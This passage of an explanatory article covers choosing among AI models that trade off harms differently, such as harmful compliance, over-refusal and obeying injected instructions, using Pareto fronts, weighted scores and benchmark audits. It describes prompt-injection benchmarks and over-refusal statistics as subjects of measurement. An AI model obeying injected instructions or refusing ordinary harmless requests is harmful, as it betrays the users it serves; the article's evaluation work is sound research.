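# Hedging across safety benchmarks with a spread of Pareto-optimal models

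## What does it mean to hedge across harm benchmarks?

Hedging across safety benchmarks means keeping a small set of AI models that balance harms differently, then choosing one once there is some evidence about the particular use. A developer might do this when they don't yet know which kind of harm will matter most in use. Developers usually decide in advance how much each harm counts and train a single model using those weights instead.

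A developer about to release a language model might run three benchmarks, each a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. The first measures how often the model helps with requests it should refuse, such as a request for a poison recipe. The second measures how often it obeys injected instructions, which are commands an attacker has hidden in a web page or document that the model reads while doing a job for someone else. The third measures over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refuses. A change in training that lowers the first rate may raise the third, so the developer has to choose a balance before knowing who the users will be. Injected instructions are the biggest concern for a firm that connects the model to its staff's email, while a pharmacy's advice line has more to fear from a model that won't discuss dosages.

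Choosing the balance between objectives early has drawbacks, which *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) describes for machine learning in general. A model trained on a fixed mixture of objectives can do well on the mixture but very badly on one of the objectives in it. People also often do not know their own preferences, or cannot express them as weights. Their preferences may even depend on the options available, as *Toward a theory of multi-objective learning* (Park and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a self-driving car that can be quicker or safer. A buyer may not know how many extra minutes of travel a given gain in safety is worth until they see how many it requires.

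### Four models and two harm rates

A benchmark risk is a model's score on one benchmark, scaled from 0 to 1 so that lower is better. A harm rate needs no rescaling, because it is already the expected score when each harmful answer counts as 1 and every other answer as 0. With $K$ benchmarks, a model $f$ has $K$ risks, $R_1(f), \dots, R_K(f)$, and can be plotted as a point with $K$ coordinates. An example with two benchmarks, four models and invented figures is enough to show the remaining terms.

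| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.22 |

B has a lower rate than D in both columns, so a buyer who cares only about these two rates has no reason to choose D, however they weigh them. One model dominates another if it is no worse on every measure and better on at least one. Súkeník and Lampert (2022) call this strong dominance in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*. Weak dominance, in their terms, requires only the first condition, so two models with identical scores weakly dominate each other.

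A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, which means that no other available model dominates any of them. A complies with the fewest harmful requests and refuses the most harmless ones, C does the opposite, and B lies between them. Their three points, (0.05, 0.40), (0.12, 0.15) and (0.35, 0.04), make up the Pareto front. If the developer could tune a model continuously from A to C, the front would be a curve, and with a third benchmark it would usually be a surface.

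A model can be Pareto-optimal and still do badly on one of the measures. C complies with more than a third of harmful requests, and it is Pareto-optimal only because no other model on the list refuses so little. Whether a model is Pareto-optimal also depends on which models and benchmarks are included. If a fifth model at (0.10, 0.10) were added, it would dominate B, and B would drop off the front. If the developer adds the test of injected instructions and D has the lowest risk of the four there, then nothing dominates D any longer and D joins the front. The more measures there are, the fewer pairs of models anyone can rank without weighing one harm against another.

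To get a single winner, the developer needs a scalarisation, a rule that turns several risks into one number to minimise. The plain average of the two rates is 0.225 for A, 0.135 for B, 0.195 for C and 0.21 for D, so B wins. D beats A on this score, but it can never beat B. Taking the worse of each model's two rates also favours B, at 0.15. With nine tenths of the weight on harmful compliance, A wins at 0.085, and with nine tenths on over-refusal, C wins at 0.071. In general, C wins when the weight on harmful compliance is below about 0.32, A wins when it is above about 0.78, and B wins in between. A developer who fixes the weight beforehand therefore fixes the choice of model, possibly without ever seeing the others. Weighted sums also miss certain Pareto-optimal models on some fronts, whatever the weights.

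Now suppose that a hospital wants the model for a service that handles patients' records, and the concern is that the model might disclose one patient's details to another, a harm neither benchmark covers. The developer must choose a model for this new harm, called the target harm, with few examples to test on, say forty conversations. If a model leaks details in 10% of such conversations, an estimate from forty has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, which is too coarse to separate two models whose true rates are 10% and 13%. The benchmarks can make up for some of the missing data if their results are informative about the new harm. If the developer assumes weak monotonicity, meaning that a model no worse on every benchmark is also no worse on the target harm, it can discard D untested and use the forty conversations to test A, B and C.

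### Hedging, and two things it is not

A developer who hedges across benchmarks keeps several trade-offs available, and prefers models that are not much worse than the alternatives on any measure. In the example, B's rate of harmful compliance is 0.07 above A's, and its rate of over-refusal is 0.11 above C's. These are B's largest gaps behind any other model on the two measures. The gaps are larger for the other two models, since A refuses harmless requests at a rate 0.36 above C's, and C complies with harmful ones at a rate 0.30 above A's. So a developer who can keep only one model, and doesn't know how it will be used, would keep B. A developer who can keep more should also consider A and C, because B is not the best choice for every use. For example, A is better by 0.07 where only harmful compliance matters. The number of models needed for a given tolerance $t$ is the size of the smallest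 t-cover, which is a set that contains, for every available model, some member at most $t$ worse on every measure. At a tolerance of 0.11, B is enough by itself.

The term "hedging" comes from the central paper on the subject, *Hedging on the Frontier* (Wegel, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for selection rules that favour the parts of the Pareto front where accepting a tiny loss on one measure would not bring a large gain on another. The last part of the paper also uses the term in a sense long established in statistics, for giving positive weight to several models at once and combining their predictions. One can average two numerical forecasts, but it is much less clear what averaging would mean when one chat model answers a question and another refuses, so the first sense is the useful one for harm benchmarks.

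Hedging across harm benchmarks is closer to the everyday idea of hedging one's bets than to hedging in finance, where a hedge is an offsetting position. The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, defines hedging as taking a futures position opposite to one held in the cash market, to limit the loss from an adverse price change. A wheat farmer who sells futures loses on the contract if the price of wheat rises, but gains on the crop. Models don't offset each other in this way, because A's caution does nothing to undo the harm that C does. Hedging one's bets suggests what investors call diversification, which means spreading money over many assets so that no single failure is ruinous. This likeness is also partial, because an investor holds all the assets at once and earns their average return, whereas the developer puts only one model into the hospital's service and must accept the harms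 of that model.

Hedge is also the name of an algorithm, which Freund and Schapire (1997) introduce in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* with the example of a gambler who lets friends place his bets and divides his stake among them in each race according to how well each is doing. In the formal version, the algorithm divides its stake among $N$ strategies in each of $T$ rounds, in proportion to their current weights. Each strategy $i$ then suffers a loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm multiplies that strategy's weight by $\beta^{\ell_i}$, where $\beta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Freund and Schapire prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the algorithm's average loss per round exceeds that of the best single strategy by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$, even if an adversary sets the losses.

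The gambler gets a result after every race and can move his money before the next one, whereas the hospital's supplier makes one choice from one small batch of test conversations. Hedge also needs no benchmarks or Pareto front. Still, one of the selection rules that Wegel and colleagues study uses a formula of the same form as Hedge's, giving each Pareto-optimal model a weight that falls exponentially with its measured loss on the new task.

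### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the idea is multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of minimising several quantities at once. *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012) traces the name "Pareto optimal" to a passage that the economist Vilfredo Pareto published in 1906. The passage describes a position from which any small move must benefit some members of a society and hurt others, but Pareto did not have an optimisation problem in mind. The mathematics dates from 1951, when Tjalling Koopmans defined efficient combinations of goods in production, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker treated the optimisation of several functions together. Neither work mentions Pareto. The earliest mathematical journal articles that Ehrgott could find with the term "Pareto optimal" date from 1970. This history left several synonyms, so the older literature also uses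 "efficient", "noninferior", "nondominated" and "admissible" for the same idea.

Optimisers in that tradition assume that they can compute each objective. In machine learning nobody can, because a risk is an average over all the cases a model might meet, and the developer sees only a sample. The Pareto front estimated from the sample may differ from the true one. Machine-learning researchers have studied problems with several objectives since the 1990s, but they have worked mostly on algorithms, and in 2022 Súkeník and Lampert found hardly any statistical theory of the subject. They and Cortes et al. provided some of the first guarantees. In *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) then asked how much data it takes to learn the whole set of Pareto-optimal models. In the talk on that work, So and colleagues said they wanted the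 whole set so that whoever deploys a model can choose according to their own preferences.

*Hedging on the Frontier* connects this line of research to the older statistical question of how to learn a new task from little data using related tasks. Wegel and colleagues reverse the problem from 2025. They assume that the benchmark risks are known exactly and ask how many examples of the new task are needed to choose a model well. Their opening illustration comes from LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes. Neither the coding ranking nor the mathematics ranking is enough to identify the best model for creative writing, but that model is on the Pareto front that the two rankings form together.

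Neither this illustration nor the paper's main argument concerns harm. The paper presents a general theory about tasks and tests it on HELM and VHELM, two public collections of results for language models and vision-language models in which most of the scores measure accuracy. Applying the theory to harm benchmarks is an inference. The definitions allow it, since they require only an average of losses between 0 and 1, and a harm rate is such an average. But whether models that do well on the old harm benchmarks also do well on a new one is an empirical question. Performance on creative writing may well track performance on coding and mathematics because all three draw on general ability. A new harm may not be related to the old ones in the same way. For example, a model could beat another on refusals and on injected instructions yet leak more patient data, perhaps because it is better at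 finding details in long records.

### Obtaining the models, thinning them out, choosing one

In the example, the four models were given. A real developer has to train a family of models with different balances or collect existing ones. Wegel and colleagues also take the models as given, so their paper doesn't help with this step, which can be the expensive part for large language models.

The next step is to thin out the set of models using only their benchmark risks. Discarding D was easy because another model dominated it. Deciding whether to keep C when B is only 0.11 worse on over-refusal requires a judgment about how much loss is tolerable. With dozens of models and ten benchmarks, hardly any model dominates another, so most of the reduction has to come from such judgments.

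The developer tests for the target harm only when making the final choice, by running the surviving models on the forty conversations and comparing their rates of disclosure. The statistical reason for keeping the list short is that each additional model increases the chance that one will look good by luck. But if the developer removes too many models, the list may no longer include one that suits the hospital.

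## Do safety and harm measures conflict?

Keeping several models costs more than keeping one, because the developer has to train, test and maintain each of them. The extra expense has no benefit if one model has the lowest risk on every measure, since that model dominates the rest and the Pareto front is a single point. Hedging is therefore worthwhile only if different models have the lowest risk on different measures, and the differences are large enough to matter.

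Evidence that two measures conflict can mean that they rank the same models differently, although one model may still come first on both. It can also mean that the measures are uncorrelated, so a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. Or the measures may trade off, so nobody can lower one risk further without raising the other, at least with the available models or training methods.

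Uncorrelated measures usually leave a few models on the Pareto front. Suppose 18 models have unrelated scores on two measures and are ranked from best to worst on the first. The model in position $k$ is Pareto-optimal only if it beats the $k-1$ models above it on the second measure, which has probability $1/k$. The expected number of Pareto-optimal models is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/18$, or about 3.5. It would be 1 if the two rankings were identical and 18 if they were exactly opposite. A front of three or four models may still include one that is nearly the best on both measures, so the size of the gaps between the models' scores matters as well as the number of models.

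### Different rankings of the same 18 models

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as an email account or a database. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether different agent-safety benchmarks rank models in the same order. They ran the official code of four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, the model reads 571 records of agents' actions and judges whether each was unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether the model follows injected instructions, with 300 cases in this audit. AgentHarm gives the model harmful tasks that take several steps, 44 of them in this audit. AgentDojo also covers injected instructions, but only five models have results on it, too few for a comparison.

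Eighteen models had usable results on the other three benchmarks. The table shows where three of them rank, with 1 as the safest. The R-Judge column uses specificity, the share of harmless records that the model labels harmless.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |

A different model scores best on each benchmark, and the best model on AgentHarm ranks last or nearly last on the other two. The choice of test cases probably doesn't explain this, because when Wang and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's cases in half, the models' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.93 or higher.

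Some of the disagreement may have little to do with caution. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the model tries it and fails, which helps a weak model such as Llama-3.1-8B. The same model gave a valid answer in only 116 of the 300 InjecAgent cases, so it resisted between 12% and 74% of the attacks, depending on how the invalid answers are counted. The scoring rule also matters on R-Judge, where the official metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, and five of the 21 models with valid answers score lower. The model with the highest specificity (the share of safe records it labels safe), o3-mini, scores 0.702.

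Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was +0.02, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. Early in the project, Wang and colleagues thought they had found a trade-off, because the correlation across seven models was −0.64. Seven models are too few to tell, because even when two measures are unrelated, the rank correlation of $n$ models varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. Wang and colleagues checked this by drawing random sets of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

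The +0.02 figure is also uncertain. It ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out, so the audit doesn't rule out a moderate relation. The closest thing to a trade-off that remains in the larger set is between InjecAgent and AgentHarm, at −0.33 across 19 models. That figure stays negative whichever developer is left out, but it is less than 1.5 standard deviations from zero.

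### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

In the audit of agents, Wang and colleagues found no association between AgentHarm safety and over-refusal across 17 models after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. This gives little support for the trade-off many people expect between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested this directly in ordinary chat. They gave 21 open-weight models prompts from four benchmarks and collected more than seven million answers, which another language model labelled as refusals, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Across the models, rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (−0.032). On one of the benchmarks, OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, refusing 0.80% of harmless requests and complying with 0.16% of toxic ones, while Airavata-7B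 had high rates of both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Two other models had results consistent with a trade-off. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and complied with 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and complied with 29.71%.

The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, which refuses nearly four times as many harmless requests as any other model. The OR-Bench rates in the paper's full results, which list 22 models, give a correlation of −0.02 with Airavata and about −0.38 without it. So models that refuse more harmless requests may have a mild tendency to comply with fewer harmful ones, although 21 models are too few to be sure of a correlation of that size. Noise in either measure could also hide a relation by pulling the correlation towards zero. When Al Hasan and Biswas used a second language model to label the answers, the over-refusal rates from the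 two labelers correlated at 0.990, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. The labelers disagreed mostly over borderline answers, such as those that give partial help after a warning.

For someone choosing a model, the Pareto front matters more than the correlation, and the OR-Bench front contains only two models. Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17% of the harmless requests, and none of its answers to the 655 toxic requests were labelled unsafe. Mistral-7B refused 0.04% of the harmless requests but complied with 13.79% of the toxic ones. Hardly anyone would accept so much more harm for 0.13 percentage points fewer refusals, so someone who cared only about these two rates could use Qwen-2.5-32B alone. That doesn't make it the safest model in general, since these prompts involve no tools or injected instructions, and a different labeller might have flagged some of its answers.

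### A trade-off within training

The answer changes when one person trains the same model in several ways, as Plaut (2026) did with four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't say by how much. Before training, one of the models guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, scoring 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of 3 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked what the dose should be, and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

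Plaut trained the models by direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of outputs and makes the better one in each pair more likely. Some runs used pairs that differed in safety, and some used pairs that differed in helpfulness. Others used both kinds in sequence, in either order, or pairs chosen by the average of the two scores. Four models, five such recipes and two strengths of training gave 40 combinations. For each combination, Plaut compared the change in safety with the change in helpfulness, relative to the starting model. The changes fell along a single downward line with an $R^2$ of 0.77, or a correlation of about −0.88.

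Some downward slope was to be expected, because many of the runs trained for only one goal. The models trained on both at once are more informative. They landed on the same line as the rest instead of above it, even though the training data contained outputs that were both safe and helpful. GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the examples, averaged about 2.5 out of 3 on each measure. The order of training also affected the results. Models trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the safety gain, whereas models trained in the opposite order kept almost none of the helpfulness gain.

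Plaut cautions that the study covers only one benchmark, one training method and four models well behind the state of the art. The runs that trained for both goals also had far fewer examples (about 2,100 to 3,600 pairs, compared with 10,000 or more for a single goal), which may be why they stayed on the line.

A second experiment shows the same pattern with a more direct measure of harm. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained models from the same starting model with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Over the six weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, each step towards helpfulness raised the average helpfulness score and worsened the average harmlessness score. They trained each model only once, but a consistent trend over five steps is unlikely to be due to chance.

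### Why both results can hold

The audits compare finished models from many developers, while the training experiments compare versions of a single model. A strong trade-off between versions of one model can disappear when models from different developers are compared. Suppose, with invented figures, that one firm can train its model to have a harmful-compliance rate of 0.10 and an over-refusal rate of 0.30, or swap the two rates. A second firm has better data and can reach 0.05 and 0.15, or swap them. Each firm faces a trade-off. But if both release their more cautious version, the second firm's model is better on both measures, and anyone who compares the two products will conclude that the measures improve together.

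In statistics this is the law of total covariance. Let $S$ be a model's safety score, $H$ its helpfulness score and $M$ the starting model it was trained from. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(S,H \mid M)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid M],\, \mathbb{E}[H \mid M]\big).$$

The first term is the average covariance among versions of the same starting model, which is negative if training involves a trade-off. The second is the covariance between the averages of different starting models, which is positive if some developers build better models. The two terms can cancel across a mixed collection of models.

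In Plaut's results, helpfulness and safety scores on the same ToolEmu tasks rise together across finished models but move in opposite directions when one of four small models is retrained. Before any of this retraining, Plaut scored 28 models and model variants using two different evaluators. The published averages give a correlation between helpfulness and safety of about +0.4 with one evaluator and +0.5 with the other. Much of that correlation comes from the GPT-5 models, which are far safer than the rest and at least as helpful as most of them.

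Al Hasan and Biswas's results also suggest that each developer tends to stay at its own point on the trade-off. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about social groups, three generations of small Llama models had over-refusal rates between 7% and 17%, while three generations of small Qwen models had rates of about 3%. Neither family complied with more than about 0.1% of the toxic prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that the later stages of training matter more than a model's size or architecture, but they don't have access to the training data that would confirm it.

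Because of this difference, the relevant evidence depends on the reader's situation. A hospital that buys a finished model can ignore the trade-offs each developer faced and look only at the models on sale. The training trade-off matters to a developer that wants to offer several versions of its own model, because those versions all start from one set of parameters.

Even a training trade-off isn't fixed, because it depends on the data. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Llama 3 whose answers passed a safety classifier 46.7% of the time. They measured helpfulness as a win rate against this starting model, whose own win rate is 50% by definition. Training for safety alone raised the pass rate to 90.4% but cut the win rate to 35.9%. Training for helpfulness alone raised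 the win rate to 68.3% but cut the pass rate to 30.0%. Training on both kinds of data together raised the pass rate and win rate to about 99.5% and 54.4%, respectively. The resulting model also beats the safety-only model on both measures, so a developer could drop the latter. The helpfulness-only model stays on the Pareto front, but few developers would want its 30% pass rate.

Huang and colleagues argue that much of the conflict comes from prompts with only one purpose. If a request is simply harmful, a safe answer has little room to be helpful, and drawing 64 answers from the model instead of 16 produced hardly any better ones. They rewrite such prompts so that each combines a harmful purpose with a harmless one, and report that this gives an average gain of 4.6% when training on both goals together. They studied chat models and Plaut studied agents, so the two studies don't contradict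 each other. But they suggest that a developer who finds a trade-off should try better training data before training a spread of models.

### Predicting a conflict before training

Training a family of models takes a lot of compute, and a single model may be enough. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two measurements that take little compute and might show this in advance. The first, the conflict rate, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with each answer scored for helpfulness and a second quality. It is the share of pairs in which a different answer wins on each quality, counting only pairs with a clear winner on both. The second is the correlation between the two qualities in the answers of a model that has been trained to imitate good answers but not to prefer one quality over another. The model generates one answer to each of 400 prompts, and an automatic scorer rates every answer on both qualities.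 A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that one model can improve on both.

They then trained models at several weights for each pair of qualities and checked whether both scores rose above the starting model's. People scored the data for the first five pairs below, and GPT-4 scored the data for the last three.

| Quality paired with helpfulness | Labels | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
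|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Human | 0.03 | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | Human | 0.07 | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | Human | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Greater length | Human | 0.23 | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Concision | Human | 0.77 | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction-following | AI | 0.16 | 0.88 | None |
| Honesty | AI | 0.18 | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | AI | 0.19 | 0.81 | None |

The predictions were good on the human-labelled data. Correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness at every weight, while concision, which had by far the highest conflict rate, traded off against helpfulness. The predictions failed on the AI-labelled data, where all three pairs looked compatible beforehand but no model improved on both qualities in a pair.

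The answers' length seems to be at least partly the cause. Models trained on the AI-labelled data produced answers that averaged up to about 970 words and often repeated themselves. Tsoi and Dönmez had the same models answer again with a penalty on repetition. Answers became 59% shorter on average, and both scores rose by more than 0.1, when most had been around 0.4. The penalty hardly changed the scores of the models trained on human-labelled data. With it, two of the three AI-labelled pairs beat the starting model on both qualities at every weight (honesty only narrowly), but truthfulness still got worse.

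Tsoi and Dönmez don't claim that this result is conclusive. The penalty changed the content of the answers as well as their length, and the same automatic scorer rated both versions, so the new answers may have been better or may only have scored better. The experiments on the two datasets also used different base models, so the datasets' labellers weren't the only difference between them. None of the eight pairs includes a measure of harm. A developer could calculate the conflict rate for helpfulness and harmlessness in the same way, but Tsoi and Dönmez didn't test whether that rate would predict the outcome of training.

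### When one model is enough

The gaps between models give a direct test. One model is enough at tolerance $t$ if it forms a t-cover by itself, as B does at 0.11 in the earlier example. In symbols, such a model exists when

$$\min_f \max_k \Big( R_k(f) - \min_g R_k(g) \Big) \le t.$$

For finished models and a few measures, the tolerance can be small. Qwen-2.5-32B meets the test on the two OR-Bench rates with a tolerance of 0.0013, and o3-mini meets it on the three agent benchmarks with a tolerance of 0.12. Whether 0.12 is acceptable depends on the harm. On AgentHarm, it means accepting a model that meets 23% of the criteria for completing the harmful tasks instead of 11%. A buyer most worried about that kind of misuse may want a second model to choose from.

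A developer who trains several versions of one model has more reason to keep a spread, because the training experiments found real trade-offs between helpfulness and safety. Before keeping a spread, the developer should check that the conflict isn't an artefact. It should hold across more than a handful of models, with more than one automatic labeller, and after controlling for answer length, and it should remain when the developer tries to train for both goals at once. If a single model is then the best on every benchmark, weak monotonicity implies that it is also at least as good as the others on the target harm. If it is only nearly the best, there is no such guarantee, because a model that is slightly worse on the benchmarks can be much worse on the target harm.

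## Why not combine the measures into one score?

A developer that finds a real conflict between harms can still train a single model to minimise one combined score, called a scalarisation. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) points out that the common ways of training chat models already work like this, since each produces one fixed balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Scalarisation has several advantages. The developer needs only one training run and has one model to test and maintain. Ordinary training algorithms already minimise a single number, so they need no changes. The simple approach also often works well. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Few for Many*, cite several studies in which a well-tuned weighted sum beat more elaborate methods that rebalance the tasks during training. The weights also record the developer's priorities, so a customer or regulator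 can dispute them. Finding the whole Pareto front takes more resources, as Cortes and colleagues note, and someone still has to pick a point on it.

Sometimes one set of weights is simply correct. Wegel and colleagues prove that this is so when the new task is a mixture of the benchmarks and the same loss applies to every case. If a share $q_k$ of the cases comes from benchmark $k$, the target risk is

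$$R_Q(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k R_k(f).$$

In the earlier four-model example, A was the cautious model, C was the permissive one, and B was in between. Suppose 2% of the requests to a service are harmful, the rest are harmless, and both kinds resemble those in the two benchmarks. A then responds wrongly 39.3% of the time, B 14.9% and C 4.6%, so C is best if all errors are equally bad. If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, the error rates on harmful and harmless requests get almost equal weight, and B is best.

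### Three scoring rules

The weighted sum gives each measure a weight $\lambda_k$ of at least zero, with the weights adding up to 1, and selects the model that solves

$$\min_f \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k R_k(f).$$

The worst-case rule ignores everything except each model's largest risk:

$$\min_f \max_{k} R_k(f).$$

The weighted Tchebycheff rule also looks for the largest term, but it first subtracts a reference value $z_k$ from each risk and multiplies the difference by a weight:

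$$\min_f \max_{k} \lambda_k \big(R_k(f) - z_k\big).$$

Here $z_k$ is the lowest risk that any available model achieves on measure $k$, or a value slightly below it. With equal weights, the rule compares the models' largest gaps, as in the earlier test of whether one model is enough. In the four-model example, it selects B.

The subtraction matters when some measures are harder than others. Suppose the lowest rate any model achieves is 0.30 for obeying injected instructions and 0.02 for complying with harmful requests. One model has rates of 0.30 and 0.25, and another has 0.32 and 0.03. The worst-case rule prefers the first model because it compares only their highest rates, 0.30 and 0.32. After the subtraction, the first model's largest gap is 0.23 and the second's is 0.02, so the Tchebycheff rule prefers the second. In their 2025 paper on learning trade-offs, Wegel and colleagues work with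 gaps for this reason, since a rule meant to serve both tasks may end up serving only one if it uses the raw risks.

The maximum isn't a smooth function, so gradient descent converges slowly on it. Lin and colleagues describe a smooth substitute, $\mu \log \sum_k e^{\lambda_k (R_k(f) - z_k)/\mu}$, which approaches the maximum as the constant $\mu$ shrinks towards zero.

### Stating preferences before or after seeing the trade-offs

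A developer who sets the weights before training has to guess what trade-off they will produce. In the four-model example, raising the weight on harmful compliance past about 0.78 switches the choice from B to A, and the over-refusal rate jumps from 0.15 to 0.40. The developer couldn't predict this jump from the weights alone. After seeing the front, the developer can ask a more concrete question: whether 7 fewer harmful answers per 100 harmful requests are worth 25 more refusals per 100 harmless ones.

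The right weights also depend on how the model is used. If 10% of requests are harmful instead of 2%, and a harmful answer is still 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, harmful compliance should get about 85% of the weight and A becomes the best choice. A developer who is quite sure about the factor of 50 but not about the share of harmful requests might still not know which model to train.

According to Cortes and colleagues, people who don't know which weights to use usually weight everything equally. With four equally weighted measures, a model with risks of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50 averages 0.14, so it ranks above a model with a risk of 0.15 on all four. Cortes and colleagues also say that preferences change over time, and that several teams working on one model may want different things from it.

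The alternative is to find the Pareto front first and state the preference afterwards. In *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, Navon and Shamsian (2020) trained one network to produce the parameters of another. The first network takes a set of preferences as input and returns a model to match, so the user can pick a trade-off after training. They intended it for applications where nobody knows the preferences until the system is running. They tested it on regression, classification and fairness problems, with networks far smaller than a language model.

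A developer that sees the trade-offs before committing to any priorities can talk itself into accepting more harm, especially if the more harmful model sells better. Recording its priorities first makes this harder. The developer can get some of the same protection by recording only the harm rates it would never accept and leaving the rest of the choice open.

### A model that no weighted sum selects

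Even a developer who could try every possible weight might miss a useful model. Take three new models with two risks each: X has (0.1, 0.9), Y has (0.9, 0.1) and Z has (0.55, 0.55). None of them dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. With weight $\lambda$ on the first risk, their weighted sums are

$$X: 0.9 - 0.8\lambda, \qquad Y: 0.1 + 0.8\lambda, \qquad Z: 0.55.$$

The sums for X and Y always add up to 1, so at every weight the smaller one is at most 0.5, which is lower than Z's sum. A weighted sum therefore never selects Z. The worst-case rule does select Z, because its largest risk is 0.55 and the largest risk for each of the other two models is 0.9.

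In a plot of the two risks, the straight line from X to Y passes through (0.5, 0.5), and Z lies on the other side of that line from the origin. A front that bulges outwards like this is called non-convex. Lin and colleagues explain that a weighted sum can't find any model on the non-convex part of a front, whereas with the right weights the Tchebycheff rule can reach every Pareto-optimal model on any front.

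Missing Z doesn't matter if only average risk counts. A developer who randomly sends half of all requests to X and half to Y gets an average risk of 0.5 on each measure, which is better than Z on both. But each request still goes to a model that is very bad on one of the measures, and an attacker who can repeat a request will soon reach whichever model complies. Someone who needs a single model without a glaring weakness would want Z, which weighted sums would never find.

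The same problem affects methods that learn the weights from examples of the new task instead of asking a person. Wegel and colleagues point out that these methods can do badly if they consider too narrow a range of scoring rules for a non-convex front, or need too much data if they consider a wide one. Their approach avoids this by comparing models from the front directly on the new task.

### Preparing for the worst mixture

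Cortes and colleagues keep the idea of a single model but drop the need to know the weights. The developer specifies a set $\Lambda$ of weights it considers possible, and the method looks for the model whose weighted sum is lowest under the least favourable weights in that set:

$$\min_f \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k R_k(f).$$

If $\Lambda$ contains every possible mixture, the least favourable one puts all the weight on the model's largest risk, and the method reduces to the worst-case rule. A smaller set gives a less cautious answer. If the developer in the four-model example knows that harmful compliance deserves at least 80% of the weight, the least favourable sums are 0.12 for A, 0.126 for B and 0.35 for C, so A narrowly beats B, the model that the worst-case rule picks.

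Training works like a game between two players, in which one adjusts the model to lower the weighted sum and the other adjusts the weights to raise it. The measures on which the model does worst gain weight, so training concentrates on them. Cortes and colleagues prove that the resulting model is Pareto-optimal if it is the only solution. If several models tie, the result might not be Pareto-optimal. For example, models with risks of (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1) have the same worst-case risk, but the second dominates the first.

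In one experiment, they trained a neural network on a census dataset, first with equal weights on several standard measures of prediction error and then with the worst-case method. Switching to the worst-case method lowered the hinge loss from 0.914 to 0.389 but raised the 1-norm loss from 0.153 to 0.845. The largest of the four losses they report therefore fell only from 0.914 to 0.845. They rescaled the losses for training, however, so the reported values may not show exactly what the method was balancing. A user who cared only about the 1-norm loss would have been much better off with equal weights.

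On the other hand, the network's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases that neither version was trained on, rose from 0.809 to 0.884. AUC improved on all three datasets in the study. This is mild evidence that guarding against the worst known measure also improves one that was left out. But AUC is another way of scoring the same predictions on the same task, and a new harm would involve different cases.

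The worst-case model is a sensible choice if the developer must release one model and will learn nothing more about its use. Otherwise, it may do worse on the risks that matter in order to guard against ones that don't. In the three-model example, a user who cares only about the first risk gets 0.55 from Z, when X would have given 0.1. Evidence about the new task can't correct this because the worst-case rule doesn't use it. In the hospital example, the rule would select the same model after four hundred test conversations as after none.

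### Setting limits instead

The strongest rival to a spread of models is a hard limit on each harm. The developer sets a maximum $\alpha_k$ for every harm and then makes the model as useful as possible within those limits:

$$\min_f R_{\text{use}}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_k(f) \le \alpha_k \ \text{ for every harm } k,$$

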